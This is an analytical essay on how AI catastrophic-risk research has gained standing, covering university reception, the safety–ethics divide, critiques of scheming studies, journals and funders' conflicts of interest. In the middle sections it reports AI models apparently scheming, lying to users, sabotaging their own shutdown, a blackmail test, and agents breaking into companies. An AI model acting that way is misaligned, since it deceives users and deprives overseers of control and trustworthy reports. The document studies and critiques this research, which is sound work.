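Amodei and colleagues wrote that researchers can discuss accidents usefully without imagining a superintelligence, and that imagining one can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. But they kept much of the older argument. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the side effects problem to Bostrom's paperclip maker, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive machines, and scalable oversight to the difficulty of supervising a superintelligence. A doctoral student could now test any of these problems in a simple simulation, and a supervisor who dismissed Bostrom's book could still approve the thesis.

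Universities opened new centres in the same period. Stuart Russell founded one at Berkeley in 2016, and Cambridge opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Their staff soon began attending the same conferences. CSER (2017), the older Cambridge centre on existential risk, reported that its three founders spoke at the California sequel to the Puerto Rico conference, and that colleagues from the new Cambridge centre and from Bostrom's institute in Oxford joined them there.

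A university centre can also lose its place. According to the Oxford institute, the philosophy faculty it belonged to stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020 and closed it in April 2024. Between those dates, Oxford used the institute's influence as a case study in the national assessment of research. The institute blamed administrative difficulties, and its closure doesn't show that Oxford's philosophers thought the work was bad. But the institute's fame, bestseller and outside money didn't prevent the restrictions or the closure.

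### Did scientists accept the danger or only the engineering?

In 2020, four years after "Concrete Problems", the computer scientists Andrew Critch and David Krueger published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which lists 29 research directions that might help to prevent human extinction. They wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. One reason they gave was that researchers explained relevant work through smaller problems, because these were more concrete. Another was that science fiction had popularised the idea first and recent media reports relied on sensational fictional images, which they called "a deterrent for some academics".

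Here two people who worked in university AI laboratories say directly that coverage harmed the field. However, they offered this as a possible explanation, without a survey or any examples of deterred academics. Krueger is also the professor who told Transformer that most academics had dismissed the subject as very fringe, so the two remarks are not independent evidence. Critch and Krueger also pointed out that computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their inventions might do, which would have kept extinction out of their papers even without films about killer robots.

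By 2020, computer scientists had accepted the engineering problems and mostly ignored the claim about extinction. A later count found a similar pattern. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,780 AI safety papers up to July 2025, and one of the two researchers sorted them by the risks in their titles and abstracts. The largest group concerned badly specified systems, which covers poor modelling choices, overfitting to one dataset and unreliable benchmarks. A smaller part of the collection concerned weapons, coups and self-improving AI.

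The extinction claim gained ground after 2022, as hundreds of scientists signed the one-sentence statement and well-known professors began to warn in public. The engineering agenda may have helped by giving researchers a respectable reason to read about the subject, or the new chatbots may have changed their minds without it. Amodei went from writing about a cleaning robot to estimating a 25% chance that things go really badly, but he was worried before he wrote the paper, so his career is no evidence that working on small problems leads people to fear large ones.

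The engineering approach also has a drawback for people who care mainly about extinction. Solving reward hacking in today's products is useful to any company, so researchers can work on it for years without asking whether their solutions would still work on a system smarter than its testers. Critch and Krueger warned that techniques that work now but fail on stronger systems could create a false sense of security.

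### Speed and scrutiny

While some researchers entered universities, others built an alternative made up of non-profits, training programmes and web forums. The main reason was speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Referees in computer science are also overworked and unpaid, and some have a chatbot do the reviewing, a practice that one of the largest machine learning conferences has condemned.

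Forum discussion is quicker and often more detailed than a referee's report, but participants choose one another. On the Alignment Forum, the more selective offshoot of LessWrong, new members must win the trust of existing ones, and the moderators say that working on alignment for a living is not enough. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not submit to conferences, they usually answered that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were too busy. The first answer is the most worrying, because researchers who talk only to colleagues will rarely hear objections their colleagues haven't thought of.

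Companies also filter what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research papers, mostly to check how they would look. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its drawbacks. If that is right, company publications contain fewer alarming results than the researchers found, whereas critics usually suspect a bias toward alarming results.

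The technology policy researcher Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues studied the AI safety community in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They examined how its members make and spread ideas through forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar), the far future and existential risk had merged into a single community, in which recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job at an AI company because of them, and reads safety papers they share. Each step is sensible, but the student's reading, career advice and research all come from the same people.

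Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites the study by Ahmed and colleagues for its account of a culture that drives much of current research and policymaking. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately did not examine rival groups in depth, so their study cannot show whether AI safety is more closed than particle physics or AI ethics, whose members also train, hire and cite one another. Agreement among ten researchers from this community is weaker evidence than agreement among ten who reached the same view separately, though a shared background does not make a claim false.

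### The divide between safety and ethics

Scholars of AI ethics, who study bias, privacy and accountability, are the obvious allies inside universities for researchers of catastrophic risk. They have had two peer-reviewed conferences since 2018. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no such conference devoted to AI safety, and had to gather part of their safety collection from the websites of 35 laboratories and other groups.

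Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They classed papers with only safety terms as pure safety, those with only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers (9.5%).

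They then mapped who had written together among people with at least two papers. Of these pairs of co-authors, 83.1% were on the same side. If two groups of similar size chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%.

The split is probably less clean than this suggests, because 51% of the 4,564 people in the network had published on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations stay within the group. If there are only two groups, with 100 collaborations between them, those percentages imply about 277 collaborations within safety and 214 within ethics. That puts 491 of 591 collaborations, or 83.1%, within a group, which exactly matches the published total. The calculation therefore seems to have assigned each author who published on both subjects to one group or left them out, and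 either choice makes the two groups look more separate.

Other results are closer to chance than Roytburg and Miller's word "schism" implies. They compared the real network with copies whose safety and ethics labels they had shuffled at random.

| Measure | Real network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes between the groups that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
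| The same for the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs linked within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

A few prolific people connect almost everyone in this network, regardless of the labels, so the dependence on a few bridging authors mostly reflects how scientists publish. The last row is better evidence of separation. But "safety" here includes ordinary work on robustness and on attacks against chatbots, and the analysis leaves out preprints and forums. It measures the distance between two large parts of computer science, and catastrophic risk researchers are only a fraction of one of them.

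AI ethics and AI safety researchers work on some of the same problems. Both try to explain models' decisions, though ethics researchers want an explanation that a person refused a loan can use, and safety researchers want one that reveals a hidden goal. Both complain about bad benchmarks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the abstracts of the two fields have grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics, although they suspect that writing with chatbots may have made all abstracts more alike. They recommend starting from shared problems, which researchers can work on without agreeing whether extinction matters more than discrimination.

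### Scheming models and signing apes

The most damaging criticism of the field's methods came from people who share its concerns. In July 2025, twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, reviewed the evidence that AI systems "scheme", or secretly pursue goals their makers did not intend. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), compared this research with the attempt to teach apes to talk. The people they thank for comments include Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50%.

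In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists raised apes among people and taught them signs. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird". The press and many scientists were enchanted. Herbert Terrace of Columbia University hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would interpret for him in the African jungle. He recorded every exchange, and when he studied the videos he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a string of repeated demands for an orange. After Terrace published this in 1979, funders withdrew.

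Summerfield and colleagues thought that scheming research had similar faults, including a frequent reliance on striking anecdotes. Reports that GPT-4 had tricked a TaskRabbit worker into solving a CAPTCHA seldom mentioned that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had done the browsing. Many studies lacked a control condition. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and its compliance showed only that models follow instructions. In other studies, the scenario made the results seem menacing. A model told both to finish its task and to allow a shutdown will sometimes choose the task, but a model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better may waver in the same way without seeming dangerous. Researchers also wrote that models "pretend" or "understand that they are scheming" without ruling out simpler explanations. As far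 as the team could tell, none of the primary studies it reviewed as evidence of scheming had been peer reviewed.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had worked on four of the criticised studies, welcomed the paper and accepted much of it. He agreed that measuring how often a model would misbehave requires good controls, but thought they mattered less when testers are looking for failures, because a single case refutes the claim that a model always follows its rules. He rejected the criticism of the language. Summerfield's team had compared a model to an actor, who can play a villain without being one. Hubinger replied that users mostly meet one role, the helpful assistant, so it makes sense to ask what that character wants.

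Hubinger's first point is sound as long as people report the result as a failure of the rules. The problem arises when a newspaper reports "we found a case" as "AI blackmails people". He thought researchers could not always foresee such coverage, which was fair in 2023 but is harder to accept now. On language, a working definition might help more than a ban on certain words. To deceive, an agent must say what it believes to be false, so a test for deception has to establish what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the obstacles, including models' readiness to play a deceptive character and the ways they are harder to interpret than animals.

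*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) provides evidence from outside the laboratory. The researchers collected more than 183,000 posts on X containing conversations with AI systems and found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which a model had apparently schemed or done something related, such as ignoring a direct instruction or lying to a user. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. These findings answer the objection that the behaviour occurs only in contrived stories. They don't show how often it occurs, because nobody knows how many conversations went well and users tend to post the strange cases. People also used AI agents far more over those months, which may explain some of the increase.

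Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested how fragile the laboratory findings are on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. When they scored the same answers with different AI judges and cut-offs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model on harmless but odd material, a set of unpopular tastes in art, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A study that finds 6% after training on bad examples may therefore have measured the effect of any unusual training. They also report that some models appeared to sabotage their own shutdown, but that two other researchers traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task.

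Their paper appeared at ICML, one of the leading machine learning conferences, and cites Bostrom on loss of control in its first paragraphs, which would have been hard to imagine ten years earlier. Criticism has not stopped this work the way Terrace's paper stopped research on ape language. Models, unlike chimpanzees, improve every few months, so a negative result about last year's model is weak evidence about this year's. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into real companies, which no critic could attribute to a contrived scenario.

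### Journals as gatekeepers

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people in an editorial to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. The editorial has no formal effect on which papers the journal accepts, but a young scientist who reads it may well conclude that working on the subject would hurt their career.

The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre on existential risk, and Matthew Connolly replied that summer with a preprint, *Nature and the Machines*. They argued that people with influence should consider what happens if they are wrong, and that *Nature*'s editors had not done so. If the editors wrongly encourage talk of extinction, they waste some attention, but if they wrongly discourage it, people may fail to prevent the worst outcome possible. Price and Connolly made this argument without trying to prove that AI will cause a catastrophe. Price had earlier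 described cold fusion as a "reputation trap", a subject so disreputable that no respected scientist dares to check it, which keeps it disreputable.

Summerfield and colleagues reject the similar argument that high stakes justify lower standards of evidence. They say that lowering standards invites groupthink, and that work which isn't credible harms the whole field. Price and Connolly's position is compatible with this, because high stakes are a good reason to investigate an unlikely claim but don't make the claim any likelier. Their argument therefore counts against telling people to drop the subject, but it doesn't give a referee a reason to accept a weak paper about it. The editors could also reply that doomsday talk does harm of its own, since they thought it fed a race to build AI.

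Since then the leading journals have opened up, though unevenly. In May 2024 *Science* published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", in which Yoshua Bengio and other prominent scientists named human extinction among the possible outcomes. It was a policy article, so its referees were not certifying a finding. In January 2026 *Nature* published a full research paper on emergent misalignment, about 11 months after a preprint had made the work famous, but the paper was about a measurable behaviour of current models. In April 2026 *Nature* ran a feature headlined "AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?" The journal had earlier asked people to stop talking about doomsday, and the feature treated it as an open question. Journalists write features, however, and the editors may judge submitted papers differently. So far the journals have published experiments as research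 and have mostly discussed catastrophe in their opinion, policy and news pages.

### Choices for a research group

Machine learning conferences accept papers already posted as preprints, so researchers can publish the day they finish and still submit for peer review. Emergent misalignment appeared as a preprint before it was published in *Nature*. Peer review takes extra time because researchers have to write the paper properly and answer referees. Posting the work on a forum first can be an easy way to catch mistakes, but it shouldn't be the last check.

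The best venue for a paper depends on who needs to be convinced. A test of deception in AI models belongs at a machine learning conference. An argument that AI could kill everyone is mostly about politics, economics and human behaviour, so a journal of philosophy, risk analysis or international relations will have better referees for it. Researchers who submit only their experiments won't learn whether other scientists would accept the argument that led to them.

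Co-authors can bring missing skills as well as a reputation. Psychologists who study animals have spent decades learning to tell whether an animal is showing intelligence or responding to human cues, but few papers on AI scheming have had one as a co-author. AI ethics scholars would be natural partners on problems that they and catastrophic risk researchers already study. Roytburg and Miller suggest a shared test in which a model must resist attempts to break its safeguards and treat different groups of people fairly.

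Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to match each claim to its evidence, since a claim about behaviour needs less support than one about its practical effect or its cause. Suppose a model scores worse after reading that a high score will prevent its release. Researchers can report the drop if they have compared the model with one that read a neutral notice. To claim that safety tests are unreliable, they must show that the drop also occurs in realistic tests. To claim that the model wants to be released, they must rule out that it was following a hint in the text, and they probably have to change something inside the model and watch the effect. The introduction can still say that the researchers fear a catastrophe, as long as readers can distinguish that fear from the results.

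Replication is the easiest way to gain trust, and the field does too little of it. A group can rerun another group's best-known experiment with a different judge and a harmless control, as Gupta and colleagues did, and publish the result whatever the outcome. Two groups can also agree to check each other's work before release, so that reporters receive the main result and its first replication together.

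## Choosing funders and disclosing interests

Most outside funding for AI catastrophic risk research comes from donors who fear a catastrophe, and several of them have also invested in AI companies. Donors helped bioethics win acceptance in the 1970s, but bioethicists had some advantages that AI risk researchers lack.

### How donors helped to establish bioethics

Until the 1960s, Americans treated doctors as the authorities on medical ethics. Heart transplants then raised new questions, as did scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Most doctors saw these questions as a distraction from medicine, but theologians and philosophers began to study them full-time and called themselves bioethicists.

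Philanthropists paid for much of their work. According to the Open Philanthropy study that also covered cryonics and nanotechnology, the Rockefeller Foundation gave substantial early funding to the Hastings Center, which ran workshops and started what became the field's leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which opened in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Its early staff wrote the textbook that many medical schools adopted. Muehlhauser estimates that $10 million to $20 million in funding from the late 1960s through the 1970s probably played a major part in transforming medical ethics. Even adjusted for inflation, that is less than the largest funder of AI safety committed in August 2026 alone.

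In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% did. The historian Robert Baker argues that bioethicists succeeded because American doctors had given up their authority over the subject. From 1903 the American Medical Association let each doctor decide how to interpret its ethical principles, so when judges and government commissions wanted advice in the 1970s, they turned to bioethicists. European doctors faced the same new technologies, but their medical societies had kept their authority. The Dutch medical association and legal officials settled the rules on euthanasia without involving bioethicists in any major decision.

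Money alone would therefore probably not have been enough. AI risk researchers have had less room to establish themselves than bioethicists had. Computer scientists rarely wrote about the harm their inventions might do, but AI companies now employ large safety teams that advise governments, and AI ethics scholars already have university posts and conferences. Established scientists who want a subject can take the funding for it, as chemists and materials scientists did with federal nanotechnology funds. Bioethicists also didn't have to prove that their problem existed, since everyone could see the transplants and the scandals. Their funders, who included a federal agency, had no obvious financial stake in their conclusions.

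### Who pays for AI risk research

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, of $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

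The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, gives rough estimates of how much the main donors give. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving differs from the organisation's own because the digest counts public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
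| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Wealthy donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and his wife, Wendy |

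Coefficient Giving's share of these totals falls from 75% in 2025 to 57% in 2026, but the newer money is not much more independent of the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI, and Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion, and its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion. If 1% of that went to AI risk research in one year, it would exceed Coefficient Giving's expected budget for 2026.

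AI companies also pay for research directly, mostly by employing the researchers, but don't publish comparable spending figures. Universities contribute professors' salaries and laboratories, which donor lists leave out. Universities struggle to compete for staff. Transformer reports that a typical doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

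Governments have become important funders of the field, but they have not overtaken philanthropists. The main government programmes announced by mid-2026, in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union, add up to about $340 million, some of it spread over four or five years. Coefficient Giving alone committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025. People who track the field's funding sometimes say that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, which is roughly true of announcements made that year. Britain promised £100 million, then about $125 million, for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, while Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. But the British money was a budget for the taskforce, not a year's spending.

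Government grants may still do more for a field's standing. At an agency such as the US National Science Foundation, outside scientists usually compare rival proposals, so a grant shows that other experts thought the work worth doing. Coefficient Giving has sped up its decisions, and a typical grant now needs the approval of one person besides the staff member who investigated it. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. That speed helps researchers who think time is short, but a sceptical professor can infer from such a grant only that the funder was convinced.

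### What a sponsor's name does to scientists' judgement

The best evidence on how experts react to funding comes from medicine. In a 2012 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School and colleagues sent summaries of trials of three invented drugs to American specialists in internal medicine, 269 of whom replied. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous the trial was and who had paid for it: a drug company, the government's National Institutes of Health, or an unnamed funder.

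The doctors could tell strong trials from weak ones and were more willing to prescribe drugs that had done well in strong ones. But when the summary named a company as the funder, they rated the same trial as less rigorous, had less confidence in its results and were less willing to prescribe the drug. The odds that they would be willing to prescribe were about half as high for company-funded trials as for government-funded ones. For example, if 50% of doctors would have reached a given level of willingness for a government-funded trial, about 34% would have reached it for the same trial with a company named as the funder.

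The doctors discounted the most rigorous company trials about as much as the weakest. Some suspicion was reasonable, because a 2017 Cochrane review found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were about a third more likely to reach conclusions that favoured the sponsor. But a doctor who discounts every company trial equally will undervalue some of the best evidence. The doctors' reaction suggests that good methods will make an AI researcher's paper more credible but will not cancel the effect of a distrusted funder.

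The effect could be harder to predict in AI. Doctors know that drug companies want favourable results, so they know which way to adjust. Readers of a study of deceptive AI may suspect a donor worried about AI of encouraging alarm, or an AI company of either hiding problems or advertising its model's abilities. Nobody seems to have run Kesselheim's experiment on machine learning referees. It would cost little to send them the same abstract with Coefficient Giving, Google, the National Science Foundation or no funder named.

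### Did donors manufacture the concern?

In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" paid for by a few billionaires. Fortune's Eva Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces his argument to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations that work on AI risk. Weiss-Blatt put the movement's funding at half a billion dollars since 2014 in Techdirt's *2023*, and later at more than $1 billion. The charge makes four claims:

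1. A small circle of donors pays for most of the field.
2. Their money made researchers worry about extinction.
3. It then spread the worry to journalists and the public.
4. The worry therefore has little basis.

The claim about the small circle is largely right. Coefficient Giving gave most of the money in 2025, and the people who give and receive it often know one another. Joe Carlsmith, who had led research on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, described his move to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president and now works there. Some critics exaggerate the sums, though. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a report that "doomers" have already spent $5.9 billion. The six funders in the table expect to have given about $2.3 billion across 2025 and 2026,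 and gave much less before that, so the report's total seems to include other causes. Coefficient Giving, for example, also funds malaria nets and animal welfare.

The order of events is evidence against the claim that money created researchers' worry. Yudkowsky's institute opened in 2000 and Bostrom's in 2005, about a decade before Open Philanthropy began making large grants for AI safety. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio built their reputations with funding from universities, governments and companies, and gave their strongest warnings only in 2023. But donors may well have influenced which researchers stayed in the field and what they studied. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, blaming a surge of interest in one method on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". The surveys showing worry among ordinary AI researchers are also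 not wholly independent of donors, because Open Philanthropy has helped fund AI Impacts, which ran them.

Donors do pay for publicity. The Tarbell Center, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, has promised $10 million for reporting on AI by the end of 2027, according to *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines showed that coverage can change opinions a little. But Sacks's own evidence is weak. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China and 39% in the United States thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, but the two countries differ in press freedom, recent economic growth and much else besides donations. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that the public mostly fears cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasise.

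The danger could be large even if donors had caused the worry about it. If someone who fears asteroids pays for a telescope, other astronomers can still check the observations. The source of the money matters more when nobody can check the result. A donor who pays for a hundred researchers' guesses about extinction has probably chosen people who already think it likely, so their agreement adds little evidence.

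### Are the warnings marketing?

Other critics think the warnings help AI companies. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that companies worth so much must appear to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than one that could end civilisation. Serazio accepts that the people giving the warnings may be sincere and the danger real. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and says the industry itself imposed the extinction story. The full charge is that companies spread the warnings, gain customers or investors from them, and use them to avoid strict laws.

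Companies helped spread the warnings but did not invent them. Ball himself cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out years before companies sold chatbot subscriptions. The industry gave an old argument a new kind of authority, because reporters assumed that people who build AI know best how dangerous it is.

It is unclear whether the warnings attract money. Anthropic's record listing came ten weeks after Coxon's posts, so the posts did not frighten investors away. But the company was growing very quickly, and Serazio offers no sales figures that would separate the effect of the warnings from that of the growth. Moskovitz, who had been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, publicly worried that the company was advancing too fast for society to control, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit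 Uneasy*. An investor who wanted a higher share price would have had little reason to voice that worry in the month of the listing.

Companies' attitude to regulation is more useful evidence, because two versions of the marketing charge imply opposite attitudes. If companies warned of extinction to obtain rules that only large firms could afford to follow, they should have welcomed strict laws. But in 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required safety plans for the most powerful models. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 a co-founder of OpenAI and a venture capital firm helped start a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

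Their resistance fits better with the version in AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, which compares AI companies with tobacco companies. On this view, talk of a distant catastrophe lets companies look responsible and offer voluntary promises in place of laws. AlgorithmWatch notes that a leading European politician praised companies' voluntary rules seconds after mentioning the extinction warning, and later tried to weaken the EU's AI Act. Anthropic is a harder case. In 2026 someone leaked a bill it had drafted. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the bill stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, but doubted it was better than no bill because it would have overridden so much state law. A company could behave like this out of cynicism, or because its leaders sincerely fear AI but also fear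 that strict rules would let a less careful rival take the lead.

The best evidence against the charge of insincerity is that some researchers gave up money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after reporters revealed it. Coxon left Anthropic before his share options vested. These sacrifices show that both men believed what they said, but not that they were right. The founders' pledge is weaker evidence, because giving away 80% would still leave them about $4 billion each on average.

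The marketing charge also only partly fits how companies treat their own researchers. A former employee told Transformer that OpenAI's screening of unflattering papers affected which projects people would start. A vague warning about future superintelligence may flatter a company in a way that a paper on how its current product deceives customers does not. Someone who suspects marketing should therefore check whether a company publishes specific failures of the models it sells. Anthropic did so when it reported the blackmail test, and Google was late with its safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

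The two charges cannot both explain where the concern came from, since one blames people who want to restrain AI companies and the other blames the companies. It is easier for both to be true today, because the same people can be donors, investors and friends of the companies' founders. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) list poorly handled conflicts of interest among the objections that AI ethics scholars make to researchers who fear extinction. Researchers can answer that objection by explaining who funds them and what those funders control, without first persuading anyone that the danger is real.

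### How publicity changes what funders support

Publicity can bring in donors, as Musk's gift after the 2015 letter suggests, but it did not start the latest rise in funding. Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled in 2025, and it committed $352 million in August 2026, before Coxon resigned in September. It said it was acting urgently because of faster progress in AI, experts' shorter forecasts and the prospect of many new donors. The news in July that OpenAI's agents had hacked other companies may have added to that urgency. When Coefficient Giving later announced more than $70 million for Redwood Research, it mentioned the group's part in the independent investigation of those attacks.

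Publicity can also make a donor more cautious. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) summarises a podcast in which Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, claimed that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around 2023 or early 2024. Habryka thought this had severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. He is not neutral, because he seeks money for his own projects. In 2026 Moskovitz was among the first backers of Habryka's new grant programme, which suggests that any such restrictions were not permanent.

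If Habryka is right, fame could push donors away from strange subjects and towards respectable ones, even though AI risk was a strange subject in 2005. A researcher with an unpopular idea would need a funder with less reputation to protect, or one whose grants attract less notice. But a donor who expects hostile reporters may ask for better evidence before funding a bold claim, which would help the field's standing. Outsiders would need to see the proposals that funders turned down to tell which effect is larger.

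A famous donor can also bring disgrace. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund paid for AI safety research in 2022 until his cryptocurrency company collapsed that November. He later went to prison for fraud, and some groups had to return grants. An interviewee in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* points out that nobody could claw back gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares in the same way. The gifts could still shrink if the shares lost value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people who know the field how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One replied that the chance was "not that low", and another wondered whether the research would matter less if AI had stalled.

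### Accepting money without losing independence

Having several donors makes researchers less dependent on any one of them, but the number of donors matters less than whether they share the same interests. Suppose an institute gets a quarter of its budget from each of four people who all hold Anthropic shares. A fall in the share price could cut all four grants at once, and all four might dislike a report finding that Anthropic's models are unsafe. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) makes this point about Redwood, whose main backer expects much of the next wave of donations to come from AI company shares. An institute with one such donor, a government grant and a university salary would be better protected, despite having fewer funders.

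A new minister can change the priorities of a government-funded institute, as happened when Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and officials may not want to fund research that embarrasses the government. Small donations from many people are the least likely to come with conditions, but they usually follow publicity, so an institute that relies on them has a reason to sound alarming.

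Funders can also reduce their own conflicts. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that the charity will receive future shares from those investments. This stops a funder from getting richer through its grants, but leaves it some interest in the share price, because a higher price would buy more malaria nets.

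Readers would learn more from a grant's published terms than from its amount. An institute can state who chose the research question, whether the funder may see results early, whether it may delay or forbid publication, and what would end the grant. The public lists now mostly give the recipient and the sum, and the funder bulletin could not find out how much Coefficient Giving gives in unlisted grants. A few grants may need secrecy, for example to protect work on biological weapons, but the terms can usually be published.

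Contracts should guarantee that researchers can publish whatever they find. Leading medical journals declared in 2001 that they would not publish trials whose sponsors had sole control of the data or could withhold the results, and machine learning conferences could adopt a similar rule. The guarantee is weaker if researchers need a new grant every year, because they can still guess what the funder would like to read. Longer grants help. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, has a three-year grant of $68 million, so it could publish an unwelcome result in the first year and still have time to find other funding.

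A group that rates AI companies needs the strictest rules on funding and disclosure. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, reports that the main funder of SaferAI, which grades companies' safety policies, is Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic. It also reports that an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its ratings and that the group publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. The article acknowledges that SaferAI has lowered its ratings three times, which suggests that it does not simply favor the companies. SaferAI could show this more convincingly by publishing its method before applying it and letting an outsider with no ties to any AI company recalculate the grades.

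Researchers should tell journalists about their funding before the interview, in a statement short enough to print: "Coefficient Giving pays about 60% of our budget. Its main donors invested in Anthropic and have put those shares in a nonprofit. No funder saw these results before we published them." Reporters with grants from the same donors should disclose those grants to their readers, as Transformer does. If Coefficient Giving funds both a reporter and a researcher interviewed for the story, a reader who learns about only one of the grants will think the story is more independent than it is.

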